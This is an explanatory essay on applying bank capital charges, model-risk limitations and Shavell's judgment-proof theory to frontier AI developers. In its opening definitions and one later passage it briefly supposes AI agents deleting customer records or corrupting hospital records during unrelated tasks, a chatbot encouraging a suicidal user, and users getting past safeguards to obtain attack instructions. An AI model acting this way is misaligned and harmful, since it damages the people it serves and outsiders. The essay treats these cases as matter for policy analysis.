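# Could capital charges for model risk discipline frontier AI developers?

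## How bank capital works, and how a frontier AI developer differs from a bank

Bank supervisors require banks to fund themselves partly with their owners' money, with more of it required when their activities are riskier. Supervisors can also require more to cover model risk, which is the risk of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or used incorrectly. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether a similar charge could make them bear the cost of the harm their systems might do depends first on how the charge affects a bank and how closely an AI developer resembles one.

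The harm at issue is AI misbehaviour, meaning harmful conduct by an AI system that its developer did not intend. An AI agent with access to a firm's computers might delete customer records while working on an unrelated task, or a chatbot might encourage a suicidal user. The term also covers harm that users cause by getting past a model's safeguards, for instance by getting it to produce working instructions for an attack on a hospital's network. The term excludes harm from a system that works exactly as its developer designed it, such as a surveillance tool.

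### Capital, reserves, provisions and liquidity

A bank's balance sheet lists what it owns (its assets) on one side and where the money came from on the other. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, divides the sources of money into liabilities and capital. Liabilities are what the bank owes to depositors and other lenders. Capital is the bank's own funds, mainly money that shareholders paid in and profits that the bank kept, and it equals assets minus liabilities. While it stays in business, the bank doesn't have to repay capital or pay dividends. So when an asset loses value, the loss reduces the owners' stake before it affects depositors' claims.

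A hypothetical bank has assets of 100: 20 in government bonds and deposits at the central bank, and 80 in loans to businesses. Depositors and other lenders supplied 91 of the 100, and the owners supplied 9.

| | At the start | After a loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds and central-bank deposits (risk weight 0%) | 20 | 20 |
| Business loans (risk weight 100%) | 80 | 75 |
| Total assets | 100 | 95 |
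| Deposits and other borrowing | 91 | 91 |
| Capital | 9 | 4 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 80 | 75 |
| Capital required at 8% | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 11.25% | 5.3% |

The capital is the 9. The bank pooled it with the other 91 and spent the total on bonds and loans, so the capital is not held anywhere as a separate sum. Reserves are assets and appear on the other side of the balance sheet. Bankers mostly use the word "reserves" for their deposits at the central bank. In the wider sense that matters for AI developers, a reserve is a stock of safe, liquid assets that a firm must hold and may not spend on its business.

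Liquidity is the ability to pay debts when they fall due. If depositors ask for 30 tomorrow and the bank has only 20 in liquid assets, it must sell loans quickly at a poor price or default, even though its capital was intact before the withdrawals. If the bank instead loses 10 on bad loans, it owns 90 and owes 91, so it is insolvent even though it still has all 20 of its liquid assets.

A provision is an accounting entry that moves no cash. When borrowers look unlikely to repay in full, the bank marks down both the value of its loans and its capital by the shortfall. Farag and his co-authors described rules under which banks did this only once a loss had occurred. *The new era of expected credit loss provisioning* (2017), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes newer rules under which a bank must make a provision for expected losses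 from the day it issues the loan. Accountants also use "provision" for a future bill of uncertain size, such as compensation to customers whom a bank misled. A developer that expected to lose a lawsuit would make this kind of provision.

Bank capital absorbs losses beyond those the bank expects. Borrowers cover the expected losses through the interest they pay. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default. It breaks even, before other costs, if it charges interest of just over 5%. A developer could likewise cover small, regular refunds and settlements from its subscription prices, so the case for a capital charge rests on harms far above the average.

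### Why capital is not cash put aside

Public discussion, including by official bodies, often wrongly describes bank capital as money set aside. The Bank of England's *What is capital?*, a public explainer last updated in April 2026, gives the second step in working out a bank's capital as making the bank "set aside a percentage of these assets as capital". The Bank had warned in a 2013 primer that describing capital as "set aside" can mislead.

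The Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion*, an extract from a book by the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, compares bank capital with the down payment on a house. When a buyer puts down $30,000 and borrows the rest, the $30,000 is invested in the house, and its value rises and falls with the house's price. Admati and Hellwig quote a banking lobby group's complaint that "every dollar of capital is one less dollar working in the economy". This is false because capital, unlike a cash reserve, is money the bank can lend or invest. Admati and Hellwig also recall a German industry association's objection that a capital requirement of at least 10% of total assets would reduce business lending by 40%. The association had assumed that banks' equity could not grow, but a bank can sell new shares or keep its profits, and lend the money.

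How much capital costs is a separate dispute. Admati and Hellwig argue that much higher requirements would cost society essentially nothing. By contrast, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee reasons in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that more capital raises banks' funding costs and so the price of credit. It weighs that against rarer and milder crises, and settles on a benchmark for the whole UK system of about 13% of risk-weighted assets. Even in the Committee's view, capital costs money because shareholders want a higher return than lenders do, whereas a reserve costs money because the funds sit in low-yielding assets. Anyone who proposes a "capital buffer" for AI developers has to say whether they mean capital or a reserve.

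### Risk weights and the loss of 5

If the requirement were a flat share of all assets, a bank would have a reason to pick the riskiest ones, since they pay more and would need no more capital. Supervisors therefore multiply each asset's value by a risk weight, a percentage that reflects its risk, before working out the requirement. The US Congressional Research Service's July 2026 briefing, *Bank Capital Requirements*, lists weights of 0% for Treasury bonds, 50% for most first mortgages on homes, 100% for most lending to companies, and 150% for unsecured loans more than 90 days overdue.

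The invented bank's risk-weighted assets are 20 × 0% + 80 × 100% = 80. The Basel Committee's international standard, *Risk-based capital requirements*, requires total capital of at least 8% of that figure and common equity, the shares and retained profits that absorb losses first, of at least 4.5%. The bank therefore needs total capital of 6.4, and it has 9. If it had lent the same 80 as home mortgages, its risk-weighted assets would be 40 and it would need 3.2. The weights therefore make a business loan require twice as much capital as a mortgage of the same size.

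Then borrowers who owe 5 go bust and pay nothing. Loans fall to 75 and capital to 4. The depositors have lost nothing, and the bank still owns more than it owes, but its capital is now 5.3% of risk-weighted assets and the minimum is 8%. To get back to 8%, it can sell new shares for 2 and keep the money in government bonds, or it can shrink its loan book from 75 to 50. Under US law, as the Congressional Research Service explains, a bank whose total ratio is below 6% counts as "significantly undercapitalized". It may not pay dividends, it has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, it may grow only in line with that plan, and the regulator can make it sell voting shares. These penalties, which get harsher as the ratio falls, enforce the minimum by starting to take control of the bank from its owners well before depositors lose money.

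### The three pillars and the buffers

The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from the major economies, writes standards that take effect only when countries adopt them. The Toronto Centre's *Pillar 2 and Beyond* (2020), a guide for supervisors, describes how the standards changed. Basel I, in 1988, used a simple set of risk weights. Basel II, in 2004, organized the rules into three pillars, and Basel III raised capital requirements after the financial crisis.

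Pillar 1 is the general minimum just described. It covers credit risk, market risk (falls in the price of what a bank trades) and operational risk, which includes fraud, cyber-attacks and failed systems. Pillar 2 is supervisory review. The supervisor examines the bank's own assessment of its risks and may require that particular bank to hold extra capital (a Pillar 2 add-on) for risks the general rules miss or understate. Pillar 3 is disclosure, which lets investors judge the bank's position.

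Pillar 2 is meant to improve banks' risk management as well as ensure that they hold enough capital, according to the Basel Committee's *Importance of supervisory review*. The Committee's *Four key principles* acknowledges that more capital is not always a lasting solution to a bank's problems, because the fault may lie in its systems and controls. Improving risk management is the more relevant purpose for AI, because the hope is that a charge would change how developers behave. Operational risk is the Basel risk category closest to AI misbehaviour, and the Bank of England says it is difficult to measure because losses are infrequent and very large, and data are scarce.

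On top of the minimum come buffers, which a bank may run down in bad times at the price of limits on what it pays out:

- The conservation buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets for every bank. A bank that dips into it must retain 40% of its earnings at first, and all of them once it nears the minimum.
- The countercyclical buffer, normally between zero and 2.5%, is for national authorities to switch on when credit is growing dangerously fast. In the United States it has always stood at zero.
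- The surcharge for global systemically important banks, those whose failure would do the most damage to the financial system, runs from 1% to 3.5%.

With the conservation buffer the invented bank needs 8.4 at the start, so its 9 leaves it a little room.

Banks also face a cruder test, the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposures with no risk weights. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) defends it as protection against errors in the weights. The invented bank's leverage ratio is 9% before its loss and 4.2% after, so it would still pass the 4% US minimum while failing the risk-weighted one. According to the Niskanen Center extract, some of the largest institutions had equity of only 2 or 3% of their assets when the crisis began in 2007.

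### The developer's balance sheet

A hypothetical frontier developer, like the hypothetical bank, has assets of 100: 30 in cash, 60 in chips and data centres, and 10 in everything else. Lenders supplied 20 and shareholders 80, so equity is 80% of its assets, compared with 9% for the bank. A rule requiring 10%, or even 30%, would not change anything the company does. Real developers differ widely in how much they borrow, and one that rents its computing owns less.

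Suppose the developer's system then causes 300 of damage to other people, and the courts hold the developer liable for all of it. Claims, including the 20 owed to lenders, now total 320 against assets of 100. If all claims rank equally and the assets sell for their full value, the victims get about 94, less than a third of what they are owed. If the lenders have first claim, the victims get 80. Second-hand chips from a ruined company would probably sell for less than their book value, so the victims would probably get even less. Despite its high equity ratio, the developer was judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause and so the threat of liability did not deter it enough.

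The ratio works for banks because a bank's losses are mainly on its own assets. A lender with loans of 80 cannot lose more than 80 on them, so the size of its balance sheet is a sensible measure of what it could lose. The worst losses a developer could cause would fall on people outside the company and have no fixed relation to what it owns, so a small company with rented computers could release a model that does enormous damage.

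Banks and AI developers also differ in how they harm outsiders. Bank regulation is meant to protect outsiders too, such as the taxpayers who pay for rescues. Farag and colleagues describe them as victims of a "negative externality", a cost that the risk-taker leaves to others. But these people suffer because the bank fails, so capital that keeps it solvent protects them. The Bank of England explains that UK supervisors therefore set most of these requirements to give a bank a 99.9% chance of surviving a year's losses. People harmed by an AI system suffer whether or not the developer survives, and its solvency helps them only to the extent that the developer compensates them.

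A capital rule could constrain the developer more if it measured capital against the developer's potential liability. The supplementary leverage ratio for large US banks is a partial precedent, because it counts derivatives and promises to lend that do not appear on the balance sheet. If a supervisor estimated the potential liability at 300 and required capital of 40% of that, the developer would need 120 and would have to raise another 40 from shareholders. Unless the rule also governed how the new money was used, the developer could spend the 40 on chips, whose value might collapse in the same event the capital was meant to cover.

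A required reserve avoids this. Say the developer must keep 50 in government bonds and may not touch them. It has 30 in cash, so it must find 20 more, and it can spend none of the 50 on its next model. The rule constrains the company however much equity it has, and the bonds keep their value even if the company's reputation suffers. Admati and Hellwig, writing for the Niskanen Center, see little value in reserves for banks because they are costly and, unless very large, do not address the real weakness, which is risky investment with borrowed money. The second objection is much weaker for a company that borrows little. The cost remains, because shareholders who hoped for the returns of a frontier AI business would earn the yield on government bonds with part of their money. That cost disciplines developers only if they can lower it by taking more care. A flat reserve of 50 would cost a careful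 company as much as a careless one, and would pay the victims of either at most 50.

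## How bank supervisors charge capital for faulty models

Supervisors vary a bank's capital requirement with the quality of its risk models, so the requirement, unlike a flat reserve, can depend on how careful the bank is. Since 2007, banks with their supervisor's permission have been able to replace the standard risk weights with figures from their own statistical models. A model that understates risk lowers the bank's requirement without making the bank safer. When supervisors find such a fault, they raise the requirement, usually until the bank has fixed the model.

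### What counts as model risk

*Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), the European Parliament and Council's Capital Requirements Directive, defines model risk as the "potential loss an institution may incur" from decisions that could be based mainly on the output of internal models, because of "errors in the development, implementation or use of such models". This is a loss to the bank itself. If its model puts a group of borrowers' yearly default rate at 1% when the true rate is 1.5%, the bank charges them too little interest and funds the loans with too little capital, and its shareholders lose money when more borrowers default than the model predicted.

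In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026, as letter SR 26-2, to replace guidance from 2011 known as SR 11-7. The new guidance defines model risk as the "potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", including the consequences of decisions based on a model's output. Even an accurate model can carry high model risk if a bank misuses it, for instance by applying a model built on loans to large companies when it lends to corner shops.

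The guidance ranks models by inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk grows with a model's complexity, the number of assumptions in it and the weakness of its data. Materiality depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the model's output, and for what purpose. Banks should also look at their models together, because models that share data or assumptions can all go wrong at once.

A "model" here is a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. Spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules don't count. The regulators also excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a generative chatbot to answer customers must therefore rely on its general controls. Other machine-learning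 models, such as one that scores loan applicants, are still covered. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin accompanying the guidance, said that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including both excluded kinds.

SR 26-2 creates no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. SR 26-2 also sets no capital charge for a faulty model. Those charges are found in the Basel Committee's standards and in EU and UK rules.

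### From a default rate to a capital requirement

The hypothetical bank of the previous section had business loans of 80. At the standard weight of 100%, it needed capital of 6.4 against them. Suppose its supervisor now lets it use its own model. The bank counts past defaults among similar borrowers, and its best estimate is that 1% of them default in a year.

The Basel formula for loans to companies starts by asking what share of the borrowers would default in a year so bad that it comes only once in a thousand:

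D = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

PD is the yearly probability of default, N is the normal distribution function and G is its inverse. R measures how far the borrowers' fortunes move together, and the formula sets it at 0.193 for a PD of 1%. The bank then subtracts PD from D, since interest and provisions should already cover the expected defaults. It multiplies the result by the share of each loan it loses in a default, here 40%, and by an adjustment for the loans' average length, here 2.5 years.

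| | Best estimate | Best estimate plus margin |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of default (PD) | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Share defaulting in a very bad year (D) | 14.0% | 16.9% |
| After subtracting PD | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| After multiplying by the 40% loss | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| After adjusting for loan length | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| Capital required on loans of 80 | 5.25 | 6.01 |
| Equivalent risk weight | 82% | 94% |

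The table's last column includes a margin of conservatism, an amount the bank itself adds to its best estimate because the estimate may be wrong. *Severity over quantity*, a 2026 European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Beyer and Kund, describes three sources of doubt that the margin should cover: weak data or methods, breaks in the historical record such as a change in lending standards, and ordinary estimation error. The hypothetical bank adds half a percentage point, perhaps because it took over a rival with incomplete default records, and its requirement rises from 5.25 to 6.01.

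Raising the probability of default by half raised the required capital by only 14%, because defaults in a very bad year rise less than proportionally with defaults in an ordinary year. The model is still worth having, since even with the margin the bank needs 0.39 less capital than under the standard weight.

A second bank with identical loans might omit the margin and report 1%. If inspectors conclude that 1.5% is more accurate, the supervisor can impose a "limitation", a correction that applies until the bank fixes the fault. It could order the bank to multiply its default probabilities by 1.5, which would raise the requirement to the same 6.01.

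In the euro area, a limitation usually starts with a bank requesting an inspection because it wants approval for a new model or a material change to an old one. The inspectors visit the bank and write a report that rates every deficiency, or "finding", from F1 (low severity) to F4 (very high). Once the ECB's Supervisory Board has approved the report, the bank has a legal duty to fix each finding by a deadline based on its severity and how hard it is to fix. The ECB adds a limitation where severe findings suggest that the model understates risk. Many inspections end without one, and Beyer and Kund cite other supervisory data in which a sizeable share of models did not understate risk.

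The limitation raises the careless bank's capital requirement to the level the careful bank already faced, but adds no penalty. If the fault went unnoticed in a model already in use, the bank keeps whatever it gained before the fault was found. A bank that expects inspectors to miss some faults would therefore gain on average by setting its margins too low, unless the repair deadlines or the risk of losing the model deterred it.

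EU law requires supervisors to review banks' internal models at least every three years. If a model captures risk badly, supervisors must ensure that the bank corrects it or offset the effect themselves, for instance with a higher multiplier or a capital add-on. If the bank cannot comply again by a reasonable deadline and the breach is material, supervisors must withdraw or restrict its permission to use the model. If the hypothetical bank lost its permission, it would return to the standard weight and need capital of 6.4.

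### Counting a trading model's bad days

Banks can test a trading model every day, whereas an estimate of loan defaults can take years to check. The model produces a daily value-at-risk figure, which is the loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. Backtesting compares this figure with the day's actual result, and a day with a larger loss is called an "exception". An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions over 250 trading days, which is about a year.

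Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors multiply the model's measure of risk by a factor that rises with the number of exceptions. If that measure is 10, the bank needs capital of 15 after a year with few exceptions and 20 after a year with many, leaving other components aside.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Basel multiplier | Older EU multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has this many or more |
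|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 3.00 | – |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.03% |

In the amber zone, the supervisor raises the bank's capital requirement. In the red zone, the supervisor raises it automatically or forbids the bank to use the model. Each trading desk also has its own test, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must go back to the standard calculation. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank cannot improve its score by losing records.

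The EU figures are minimums set by Article 366 of its Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulatory back testing and multiplication factors*. They apply to a different measure of risk, so only the proportions are comparable. Those hardly differ, since ten exceptions raise the multiplier by a third on either scale. EU banks still use the older scale. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date* reports that the EU delayed the new framework until 1 January 2027 because other jurisdictions were behind schedule. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* announces further changes that will apply for three years from that date. The Commission expected the UK's rules on internal trading models to start in 2028, and noted that the United States had published a new proposal in March 2026 with no start date.

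The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that there are three zones instead of a single pass mark because any one cut-off would penalise too many accurate models or pass too many faulty ones. Even with 250 tests a year, an accurate model will have five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years through bad luck alone. A model that covers only 98% of days, and so produces twice as many exceptions as it should, will have four or fewer in 43.9% of years and incur no charge.

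The higher multiplier, like a limitation, is a correction. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the model covers 98% of days. If trading results followed a normal distribution, the bank would have to raise the model's figure by about 13% to restore 99% coverage, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. The Committee chose its increments partly with "fat tails" in mind, meaning that extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. The higher multiplier lapses as the bad days drop out of the 250-day window, so a bank's requirement might fall a year after one turbulent spring even if the bank has repaired nothing.

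### Add-ons as a last resort

Some faults do not fit into a formula. A bank's managers might ignore a reasonable model, or its data might be so poor that nobody can say how far off the estimates are. Pillar 2, under which supervisors set requirements for individual banks, seems the natural place to charge for such faults, but European and British supervisors use it for model faults only reluctantly.

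In June 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA) published guidelines for the EU's national supervisors and the ECB that apply from January 2027. The EBA's *Guidelines (revised) on common procedures and methodologies* (2026) tell a supervisor who finds a faulty model to use Pillar 1 first, by making the bank adjust the model or add a margin of conservatism. The supervisor may set a Pillar 2 add-on only if that is impossible, and only as an interim measure while the bank repairs the fault. Similarly, the supervisor may charge capital for weak governance and controls only if other measures have failed or would not be enough.

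Supervisors must also avoid charging twice for the same fault. Many banks will face an output floor, which stops their own models from cutting risk-weighted assets below a set share of the standard calculation. Suppose a bank's model gives risk-weighted assets of 50, and its supervisor has imposed an add-on because that figure is too low. If the floor then raises the figure to 58, the supervisor must remove whatever part of the add-on covered the same gap.

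In the UK, when a bank holds too little capital because its credit or trading model is deficient, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, makes it repair the model. The PRA doesn't cover the shortfall by increasing Pillar 2A, the add-on that forms part of the bank's minimum capital requirement. It sets out this approach in a statement of policy that had not taken effect when it was published in July (PRA, 2026).

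The PRA does charge for bad management, through a separate buffer on top of the minimum. If a bank's risk management and governance are significantly weak, the PRA can increase that buffer by up to 40% of the common equity the bank needs to meet its minimum, and the increase stays until the bank fixes the weaknesses. On standard weights and with no Pillar 2A requirement, the hypothetical bank needs common equity of 4.5% of 80, or 3.6. The largest possible charge is 40% of that, or 1.44, about twice the 0.76 charge for the faulty default estimate.

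The PRA may also tell a bank how large the charge would be and then delay imposing it to give the bank time to improve. A bank that acts quickly can avoid the charge entirely. Of the instruments described here, this one comes closest to a charge on how a firm behaves. But no formula connects the 40% to a loss the weakness might cause. Supervisors have to judge how bad the management is and put a number on it, and the PRA has colleagues review each decision to keep the numbers consistent.

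### What drew the largest charges in the ECB's inspections

Limitations are mostly confidential, so outsiders have known little about how large they are or what triggers them. Beyer and Kund had access to the ECB's records and read the decisions that followed inspections of credit-risk models from 2014, when the ECB took over supervision of the euro area's large banks, to the end of 2020. For each of the 267 inspections that ended in a limitation, they recorded the risk-weighted assets the limitation added and matched them to the findings in the inspectors' report.

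The paper set out to settle a disagreement among supervisors, some of whom worry that many small deficiencies add up to a bad model, while others think a few severe ones do the damage. It followed 50 banks over 24 quarters, after excluding one whose limitations far exceeded the others'. On average, a bank had about 86 open findings in a quarter: 16 at F1, 40 at F2, 24 at F3 and between six and seven at F4.

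Only the number of F4 findings, the most severe grade, had a measurable effect on the size of a bank's limitations. F1, F2 and F3 findings had none, even in combination with more severe findings. With controls for the bank's size, profitability, business mix, spare capital and loan losses, each additional F4 finding was associated with extra risk-weighted assets worth about 0.05% of the bank's total assets. For a bank with €500 billion in assets, that is €250 million of risk-weighted assets, which would require €20 million of capital at the 8% minimum.

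The second result is that banks' most serious breaches tended to fall under the legal provisions on how they collect, store and handle the data that feed their models. Of the findings under these provisions, 8.4% were F4, against 5.7% of the others. A bank that breached at least one of these provisions had limitations larger by about 0.6% of its total assets, other things equal. For the same €500 billion bank, this would mean about €250 million in capital. The two groups of findings differed less in severity than the F4 figures suggest, since the share of F3 findings was almost the same in both. The effect of data breaches on limitations was not statistically significant in one of the robustness checks, while the effect of F4 findings held in all of them.

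The main result is partly circular. ECB supervisors grade the findings and also decide on the limitation, which they impose where severe findings suggest that a model understates risk, so the two are likely to be related. The study shows how supervisors correct for the faults they find. It cannot show that banks with more F4 findings went on to lose more money, because it uses that correction as its measure of model risk.

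Banks with more spare capital received larger limitations, and banks with heavier loan losses received smaller ones, which hints at how hard it is to price model risk. Beyer and Kund suggest that a portfolio with many defaults gives a bank more data and so a better model. They also consider that supervisors may use their discretion inconsistently, or that some banks look well capitalized only because their models understate risk. They do not oppose discretion, since banks might learn to game a purely mechanical scoring system.

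Limitations required the banks to hold tens of billions of euros in additional common equity, while the ECB's fines and other sanctions over the same period came to €44.3 million. These sums aren't directly comparable, because a bank loses the money it pays in fines but its shareholders still own the extra capital. If shareholders want a return 8 percentage points higher than lenders do, €10 billion of extra capital, the low end of that range, would cost banks about €800 million a year. That is some 18 times what the ECB collected in sanctions over the whole period.

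### Whether banks fix the fault

A bank that faces a higher capital requirement can comply by raising capital, by cutting its lending or shifting it to safer borrowers, or by fixing whatever led the supervisor to raise the requirement, though only the last of these removes the risk.

Economists have studied the first two closely. In 2011 the EBA told a group of large European banks to raise their core capital to 9% of risk-weighted assets by the middle of 2012. It chose the largest banks in each country until they made up at least half of that country's banking sector. A medium-sized bank could therefore be included in one country while a bank of the same size was excluded in another, so researchers could compare similar banks fairly. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, 2019) found that the selected banks met the target by cutting their risk-weighted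 assets, and did not raise their equity relative to similar banks outside the group. They lent less to companies and households, and companies that depended on them then grew and invested less.

That exercise set one target for every bank in the group. Requirements that differ from bank to bank are closer to a charge for model faults, and the evidence on them is similar. De Jonghe, Dewachter and Ongena (2020), in *Bank capital (requirements) and credit supply*, combined Belgian supervisors' Pillar 2 decisions with a national register of loans to companies. Banks whose requirement went up supplied less credit. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used the individual requirements that UK supervisors had set for banks since the first Basel accord. Banks lent less when their own requirement rose. Branches of foreign banks, which were not subject to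 UK capital rules, lent more and offset about a third of the reduction.

Bank-specific charges do change banks' behavior, and the best-documented change is that banks shrink. A supervisor worried about a reckless lender may welcome that. But all three studies measured capital and credit, so we can learn little from them about whether the lender becomes less reckless per loan. None of them tracked how soon a bank repaired a defect in its systems.

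The most direct evidence on repairs is a side remark by Beyer and Kund. Limitations grew over the years relative to banks' total assets, partly because inspectors raised new findings faster than banks closed old ones. They write that repairs take a substantial amount of time. The charges may still have worked, since the ECB was inspecting many models for the first time, as part of a review of the largest ones that began in 2016, and rebuilding years of default data is slow even for a motivated bank. But the extra capital evidently did not get every model repaired quickly. The same records could show whether banks close a finding sooner when it comes with a limitation, which would be a better test than any of the studies above, but Beyer and Kund used the records to explain the size of limitations instead.

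In principle, the bank's incentive to repair its model is easy to calculate. If the hypothetical bank has €80 billion of loans, the limitation requires €760 million of extra capital. If shareholders again want 8 percentage points more than lenders, that capital costs the bank about €60 million a year. A €100 million repair would pay for itself in less than two years, but a €1 billion repair would take more than 16, and the bank may prefer to keep paying for the extra capital if its supervisor lets it. Admati and Hellwig, who think capital costs society next to nothing, would expect the yearly cost to be much lower and the incentive correspondingly weaker.

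Supervisors legally require banks to address each finding by a deadline rather than rely on that calculation, and they can bar a bank from using the model. When a bank repairs a model, it is therefore hard to tell how much of the effect came from the capital charge rather than the orders that accompanied it.

### What a supervisor of AI would have to measure

Whatever their weaknesses, these charges rest on comparing predictions with outcomes. If a bank predicts that 1% of its borrowers will default, it can later count how many did. Banks have good records of defaults and trading losses because these events cost them money. A bank knows when a borrower stops paying and, every evening, how much its traders have lost.

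AI misbehaviour mainly harms people other than the developer. If an AI agent corrupts a hospital's patient records, the hospital may not work out which system was responsible, and the developer may never hear about it. Individual incidents are reported, but nobody has a count of harms that could be divided by the number of uses and compared with an earlier estimate of the failure rate. The catastrophes most relevant to a capital charge cannot be counted because they have not happened.

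The word "model" also means different things in the two fields. A bank's model estimates risk and is faulty when its estimate is too low, whereas a frontier AI model can itself cause harm. To impose a limitation on an AI developer, a supervisor would need, in order, the developer's own estimate of the harm its system will cause, evidence that the estimate was too low, and a factor to multiply it by. Until developers produce estimates that somebody can check, the easiest part of bank practice for a supervisor to copy is the PRA's charge for weak management, which needs no loss data and depends almost entirely on the supervisor's judgement.

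## Would a financial requirement make a developer take more care?

Copying bank supervision would achieve little if developers paid the charge and carried on as before. The argument that they would take more care has three premises:

1. Developers do not bear the full cost of the harm their systems might do, so they do too little to prevent it.
2. A developer with more of its own money to lose will do more.
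3. A supervisor can set a lower requirement for a developer that makes its systems safer, and so reward safety directly.

Economic theory gives good reason to expect developers to take too little care when the harm they could cause exceeds what they could pay. Correcting this by putting more money at stake would take very large sums, and rewarding safety requires a supervisor who can recognise it.

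### The judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out how judgment-proof parties behave in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his model, a party that might cause an accident decides how much care to take. If x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care and h the harm, society does best when the party minimises

x + p(x) × h

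In other words, it should spend on care until one more dollar prevents just one dollar of expected harm. But a party whose assets, y, are smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimises

x + p(x) × y

It therefore takes too little care, and the smaller its assets, the less it takes. If it owns little enough, it takes none.

In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, because they can lose only what they have. This limit also leads people into activities they should stay out of. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it could never pay more than the $100 million. A frontier developer likewise decides both how carefully to test a model and whether to release it.

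The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a party pay for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. A party can therefore avoid liability altogether by taking enough care, whereas under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes and care only makes a payment less likely. Shavell shows that some parties with too few assets for strict liability to make them take enough care will do so under negligence.

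### What a minimum asset requirement does

One remedy is to let only parties with enough assets take part. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such a rule benefits society by excluding the parties with the least to lose, who would take the least care. In his main model each party's wealth is fixed, so those who meet the requirement already had the money, and the rule gives them no new reason to take care.

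In one of his examples, an accident does harm of 100 and has a 10% chance of happening however careful people are, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and should stay out, while one-third would gain 15 and should take part. Anyone with assets below 50 expects to pay less than 5, so they go ahead even if they would gain only 5. Requiring assets of at least 50 stops them, but it also stops people with less than 50 who would gain 15.

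Because a minimum asset requirement can shut out people whose activity is worthwhile, the best minimum in Shavell's model is always lower than the harm. If the harm is 100, setting the minimum slightly below 100 would admit people who have almost the full harm at stake and so take almost the right amount of care. For AI, a minimum equal to the worst harm a model might do could leave only a few very large technology companies in business and shut out small developers with useful, fairly safe products.

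Companies, unlike the people in this model, can raise money. Shavell concludes in his closing remarks that this makes the best minimum asset requirement higher, because fewer worthwhile businesses have to drop out. He also cites a 1995 model by the economist Pitchford in which an asset requirement makes owners put more capital into their firms, which then take more care. A requirement would have this effect on a developer only if its owners had to put in money they would otherwise have kept elsewhere.

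Shavell also argues that financial requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers. Customers who understand a risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which already gives the firm a reason to make it safer. A charge on AI developers is therefore easier to justify for harm to outsiders, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help.

### A harm of $200 billion

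Suppose a developer's system has a 1% chance each year of doing $200 billion of harm to outsiders, so the expected harm is $2 billion a year. The developer could halve that chance by spending $0.6 billion a year on longer testing and closer monitoring of how its models are used. This would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year, leaving society $0.4 billion a year better off.

The developer's owners have $30 billion to lose, and the law makes the developer liable for all the harm it causes. The precaution would lower their yearly chance of losing the $30 billion by half a percentage point, which is worth $0.15 billion to them. The precaution would cost $0.6 billion, so the developer doesn't take it.

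The developer's decision could change if its owners had a larger stake. The precaution pays for itself once their stake reaches $120 billion, because half a percent of that is $0.6 billion. They would have to put in another $90 billion.

The other way is to leave the stake at $30 billion and offer a safety discount on a required reserve. Suppose the developer must keep $15 billion of its assets in government bonds, and each dollar held this way costs the owners 5 cents a year in lost returns. The supervisor lowers the requirement to $6 billion for any developer that takes the precaution. The $9 billion discount saves the owners $0.45 billion a year. Added to the $0.15 billion they already gain from a lower risk of ruin, this just covers the cost of the precaution.

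The discount encourages care because holding a reserve is expensive, so a careful developer saves money by holding a smaller one. That also leaves less money for victims to claim. To grant the discount, a supervisor must be able to observe the precaution, and a supervisor who can do that could simply order the developer to take it. Shavell leaves direct regulation out of his 2005 model because he assumes that the state cannot observe care.

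A discount still has an advantage over an order, because the supervisor doesn't need to know what the precaution costs. The developer already gains $0.15 billion of the $1 billion a year that the precaution is worth. A discount of $17 billion would be worth the remaining $0.85 billion. The developer would then take the precaution if it cost less than $1 billion and refuse it if it cost more, which is what society should want. An order might force the developer to spend $1.5 billion to prevent $1 billion of harm.

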